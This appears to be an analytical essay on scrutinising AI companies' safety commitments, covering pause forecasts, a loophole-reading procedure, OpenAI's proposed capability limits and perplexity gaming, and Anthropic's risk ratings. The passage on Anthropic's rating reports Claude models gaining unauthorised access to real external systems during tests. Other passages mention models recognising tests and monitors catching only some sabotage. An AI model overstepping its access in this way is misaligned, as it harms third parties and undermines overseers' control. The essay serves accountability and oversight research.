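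How a question about pauses resolves depends heavily on its criteria. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether one of the companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The forecast was 2.5% in mid-2025 and had fallen to 0.1% on Metaculus by October. Under the criteria, which Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* reproduces, a pause of any length counts.

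Solflare's later and much broader question, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, resolves to yes if one of four companies pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027, with The New York Times as the source. Traders put the chance at 13% in June 2026. In August OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model. Fortune (2026) then reported that the company had a monitoring tool that triggers an automatic pause if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. The rule's literal wording might cover even a brief automatic pause, although many traders were probably thinking of a company stopping its main research. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" like this among the common faults in forecasting questions.

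Two questions on the forecasting site Manifold about the same part of Anthropic's policy also had different results. The policy used the label ASL-3 for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* resolved to yes in May 2025. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required the company to state this "without hedging". Anthropic had announced only that it had "activated" its ASL-3 protections, which is not quite the same as saying that a model had reached that level. In October the second question was still open, at 89%. It depended on a company using particular words, and Metaculus advises question writers to avoid that.

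The closest real example to the three questions above is Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023)*. Traders bet on whether the security commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would make the company pause scaling for at least a month. The question's creator and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, would decide the outcome together. If they disagreed, the creator would ask five other named people in turn. Manifold's probability was 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October.

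One reader asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments. The author replied that the question would resolve to yes if the replacements were roughly stronger in every respect, and to no if the commitments changed in other ways. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, so this rule probably points to no unless the judges find a qualifying delay before then.

Forecasters could have recorded that change directly with a separate question about amendment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, but acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists new versions in 2024 and 2025 as well, so a forecaster should expect some amendment in most years. It is harder to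 predict whether the next one will loosen a particular promise, and answering that question requires a saved copy of the current text.

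## A procedure for reading a new AI safety claim

One careful reader with a saved copy of the text can look for loopholes without inside access. The steps below combine methods from contract law, surveys and forecasting. Nobody has tested them together, and some have much better support than others.

1. Save the dated text, along with any documents it refers to. Zhu's finding that companies often leave changes out of their accounts of a revision is good evidence for this step. Even an honest correction can mislead someone who has only one copy. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its safety report on Claude Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. In August the company raised its rating to "low". Someone who had saved only the uncorrected summary would have seen no change.

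2. Collect the ordinary reading from people who neither wrote the statement nor attacked it. Describe a specific act and ask whether most readers would think the statement rules it out. Ten people are not a proper survey, but they can expose a bad guess. If the audience were evenly split, nine or more out of ten people picked at random would favour a given reading only about 1% of the time. The experiments on insurance wording and plain meaning support this step well, since both laypeople and lawyers often misjudged how others read a text.

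3. Mark who is bound, the act, the trigger, the standard, the exceptions, the judge, the remedy and the power to amend, and write "none" where the text is silent. Before doing this, check that the speaker could break the statement at all. Researchers designed similar lists to describe rules, not to find loopholes, so the support for this step is indirect.

4. Write a narrow reading and a concrete scenario for each gap. Drop any reading that makes another sentence in the document pointless, as a court would. EFF's warning about location data and Stein-Perlman's post about OpenAI's framework show that readers can find real gaps this way in advance. They don't show how often such warnings are right.

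5. Check motive and precedent. Work out what the speaker would gain in each scenario, and whether anyone in a similar position has read the same word narrowly before. Precedents made the objections to the Pentagon clauses much stronger. But most well-known precedents are scandals, so they should raise the estimated risk only modestly.

6. Ask the speaker a question that is cheap to answer. It should describe one act, involve no secrets and allow a yes or no. Set a deadline and record silence separately from a refusal. The case for treating a refusal as evidence is mostly theoretical.

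7. Propose better wording that closes the gap but keeps any flexibility the speaker has good reason to want. A survey can test whether readers understand it better. If nobody can write a clearer sentence, the gap may be innocent.

8. Record a probability and what would prove the reader wrong. For a promise, the four-step formula in the section on forecasting can help. Fischhoff's experiment on hindsight is a strong reason to do this before the outcome is known.

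### Does OpenAI's proposal commit anyone to anything?

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how capable it becomes relative to people.

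Downes's short commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) quotes two principles. One is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The other is that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

Neither principle names a company, and both use "should", which belongs near the bottom of Zhu's ladder with "recommend". OpenAI could train a much stronger model next week without any agreed limit and not break either principle.

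Altman and Brockman also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They add, "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They are stating a preference and recommending that companies commit to it, though this sounds more like a promise. Even if OpenAI has committed itself this way, outsiders could prove a breach only after people had lost control.

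The proposal therefore doesn't yet commit anyone to anything outsiders could check. This is normal for a proposal, and becomes a problem only if people treat it as an existing safeguard.

OpenAI had made a firmer statement in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that when proceeding would pose an unacceptable risk, "we will slow or stop the development or deployment" of systems OpenAI cannot sufficiently safeguard. This sentence names the company and uses "will", although OpenAI still decides what is "unacceptable". Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its word should save both this sentence and the November proposal.

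Nobody appears to have surveyed how the public understands the proposal. Constantin's headline presents it as something OpenAI wants, while Downes, who writes a newsletter on online learning, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. These are only two readers, and Downes is a critic. It would be better to ask ten other people, "If no other company agrees, would most readers think OpenAI has promised to limit its own models?"

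### Gaps in the proposed agreement

The proposal could still become a commitment, so gaps are worth looking for now. In the table's invented scenarios, several companies adopt the two principles as written. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

| Part | Wording | Narrow reading | Scenario |
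|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | "Every frontier lab" should be willing | Only companies that have signed | OpenAI trains three stronger models while talks continue |
| Act | "Progress beyond" a threshold | Releasing a model | A company trains a model past the limit and uses it only internally |
| Trigger | "Capability thresholds" | Any number the companies choose | They set the first limit beyond every model they plan to build before 2029 |
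| Standard | "Sufficient safeguards" | Safeguards the company thinks sufficient | Monitoring catches 60% of sabotage attempts in tests, and the company calls this enough |
| Exceptions | None stated | An agreement binds only while rivals comply | A company crosses the limit because a rival that never signed already has |
| Judge | None named | Each company judges itself | The staff who built the safeguards approve them |
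| Remedy | None stated | A breach has no consequence | A company crosses the limit, apologises and keeps using the model |
| Power to amend | "Evolving limits" | The companies may loosen a limit at any time | They loosen it a week before a new model would cross it |

The power to amend the limits is probably the most serious gap. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. Suppose the companies agree that AI may score at most twice as high as people on a set of tests. If people score 100, the limit is 200. If people using AI tools score 180 and the companies count those scores, the limit rises to 360, so progress in AI would loosen the limit on AI.

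OpenAI promises in its published principles to be transparent about when, how and why those principles change. If every company in the agreement made a similar promise, it would be harder, but still possible, for them to loosen their commitments quietly.

The standard is slightly clearer than it looks in the table, because Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, also calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). But it treats full safety cases, like those in aviation, as an "aspirational north star". A company could therefore produce the documents without making a convincing case that the model is safe.

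### How a company could get around a perplexity limit

OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, made the case for this a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text.

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text of N tokens the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is:

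perplexity = exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The expression inside the outer brackets is called the loss, here ln 8, or about 2.1. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and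 teaches the model tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep making the model more capable through reinforcement learning.

Kaplan works for a competitor, and Anthropic may prefer a measure that constrains OpenAI more than itself. But he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate, which makes it less likely that he is only trying to obstruct. Whatever his motives, readers can check his main objection against evidence from people outside both companies.

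Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test text.

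Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much capping perplexity would slow progress, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies' closed models, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if companies responded by putting more effort into other methods.

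A company could also change the score without changing what the model can do. Mowshowitz notes that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other uses 80 longer tokens, its loss per token is 2.5 and its perplexity is about 12.2. A company that had to keep perplexity above 10 could comply by switching to longer tokens. Measuring loss per character would close this loophole.

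It would not close every loophole. A company could stop what it calls "pretraining" early and train the model on the remaining text in a later stage with another name. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed basing limits on loss "and other measurements", so tests of the finished model might catch some of this.

Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people at research or persuasion. Someone would have to decide which score is too far beyond human ability, and that decision may matter more than the accuracy of the measurement.

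### From gaps to a question and a forecast

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to leave the details open, since companies can hardly agree on a limit that one of them has already set. It also argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But a proposal that depends on rivals' agreement lets OpenAI take credit for caution without changing what it does.

The evidence from OpenAI's conduct is mixed. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The company also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". But Fortune (2026) reports that a critic of OpenAI's earlier policy ideas pointed to its executives' support for Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry and has Brockman as a leading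 donor.

Earlier proposals also left out details. In a 2023 proposal on governing superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds on AI systems, but that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In the new November proposal, Altman and Brockman again leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In September, Pachocki called for mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Mink judged in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that this plan needed specifics. The November proposal adds a way to measure progress but, unlike Pachocki's essay, names no possible enforcer.

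The most useful question for OpenAI is, "If no other company has adopted a limit by 1 July 2027, will you apply one to your own models?" Kaplan understood Pachocki to mean that companies could adopt common limits individually, while Altman and Brockman ask them to agree. A yes or no would settle which of these OpenAI intends without revealing anything about its models.

A clearer commitment might read:

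> From 1 July 2027, OpenAI will stop training and using any model that crosses a published limit on either loss per character or test scores after all training. This includes internal use. It will resume only after a named outside body publishes a finding that people can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI will do this whether or not other companies do, and will announce any change 90 days before it takes effect.

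OpenAI might reasonably object to acting alone. It could replace "whether or not other companies do" with a list of the companies that must join first, so readers would at least know the condition. The draft also relies heavily on the outside body, which would need access to the models and independence from OpenAI.

The reader could forecast whether OpenAI and at least one other leading developer will publish the same numerical limit, and commit to observe it, by the end of 2027. The Metaculus forecasters who gave a joint commitment by three companies a 10% chance in 2025 were right to doubt it. Since then, senior scientists at two companies have published their curves within two weeks of each other, so 15% is a reasonable starting estimate.

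The reader could also give a 90% chance that OpenAI releases a model with lower perplexity than GPT-6.2 before any such limit applies to it, because Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph already includes a stronger internal model. If OpenAI instead adopts a numerical limit on its own, or delays a model because of one, a reader who dismissed the proposal as empty will have been wrong.

### Anthropic's "low" risk rating

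*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two versions of the same model on 9 November, with Mythos available only to approved organisations. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept its rating of the misalignment risk at "low". The rating is a description, not a promise, so the question is whether it is accurate.

The rating covers less than a casual reader might think. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, says this category concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and hide it. The danger is that such a system takes actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". The rating could therefore still be correct if criminals used the model to empty thousands of bank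 accounts.

"Low" is also vague, and Anthropic decides what counts as low. METR, which reviewed a different part of the company's February risk report, concluded that the report didn't adequately support a "very low" rating for automated research. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low, but he disputes Anthropic's separate judgement that the model has not crossed its threshold for automated research. One sign of crossing that threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, and METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

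A sincere risk rating can be based on incomplete evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January. Anthropic discovered it in August, so it did not know about the incident when it rated the risk "very low" in June. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

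*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists reasons its misalignment rating might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

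A simple question would be, "Do you put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next year above 1%?" Better wording would give a probability range, the period it covers, the date of the evidence and the safeguards the estimate assumes. A reader might give a 30% chance that Anthropic rates this risk above "low" for any model by the end of 2027, since it has raised the rating once in 2026. An outside review would prove the November rating wrong if it showed that the evidence Anthropic had at the time pointed to a higher risk. A later increase in the rating would not be enough, because a newer model might be more dangerous.

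### The costs of close reading

A reader who examines more parts of a statement will raise more false alarms. Suppose a reader checks eight parts of a sound statement and has a 10% chance of seeing a false gap in each. If the mistakes are independent, the reader will find at least one false gap in 57% of sound statements. To reduce false alarms, the reader can publish a gap only if it comes with a specific scenario that other people also thought the statement ruled out. This rule will exclude some real loopholes, especially in technical passages that few people understand.

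Close reading may also lead companies to publish less if critics use what they disclose only to attack them. OpenAI took a commercial risk by publishing its perplexity scores, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for them before criticising them. He also called on Anthropic to publish its own scores, and Anthropic did so four days later. Critics should also compare a statement with what other companies have published, so that a company that says nothing isn't judged more favourably than one with an imperfect policy.

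Asking for precision can produce a rule that doesn't serve its purpose. If critics had demanded a single number from OpenAI, they might have got a perplexity limit that didn't cover reinforcement learning. The proposed wording adds test scores to avoid this, but companies can train models to do well on particular tests. Before recommending a precise rule, a reader should therefore describe the easiest way to satisfy it without making anyone safer.

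### How to test the procedure

A fair test would begin with statements whose outcomes nobody knows. Researchers could choose a group of AI companies and government agencies and collect every safety statement they publish over six months, saving each text and its supporting documents on the day of publication. They would then draw a random sample without excluding vague statements.

They would then randomly assign readers to two groups. One group would learn the procedure, and the other would look for ways the speaker could get around the statement without it. Both would get the same documents, pay and time, because extra time alone might improve the results. Each reader would name up to three acts and estimate the chance that the speaker does each one within two years and still claims to have kept to the statement. Readers would also estimate the overall probability that the speaker uses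 any loophole in the statement.

A separate sample of the public would judge which of the acts each statement ruled out. Researchers would rewrite all the acts in the same style, shuffle them and mix in some implausible ones, so that nobody could tell which group had proposed them.

Two years later, investigators who had not seen the predictions would collect evidence of what each speaker did. Coders who didn't know where the acts came from would independently decide whether each act had happened and whether the speaker claimed to have complied. The investigators would also look for loopholes that no reader had predicted, so that the study could count missed loopholes as well as false alarms.

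The study would have to be large. Suppose speakers use a loophole in 5% of statements, and trained readers predict 70% of those cases while untrained readers predict 50%. If one reader from each group saw each statement, researchers would need about 1,900 statements, to include about 95 with used loopholes, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A study of 100 statements could still test whether trained readers predict better what the public thinks a statement rules out.

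The procedure should also beat a simple guess. If speakers use loopholes in 5% of statements, someone who gives every statement a 5% chance will get a Brier score of 0.0475, where lower is better. If trained readers score above that, their probabilities are less accurate than the simple guess, even if they find more loopholes than untrained readers.

Asking a company about a gap may lead it to close the gap, which would make a good prediction look like a false alarm. Researchers could therefore send questions about a random half of the statements and keep their predictions about the other half sealed. If companies used fewer loopholes in the statements they were asked about than in the others, that would be evidence that asking works. But if a gap could soon lead to serious harm, the researchers should warn the company immediately and analyse that case separately.
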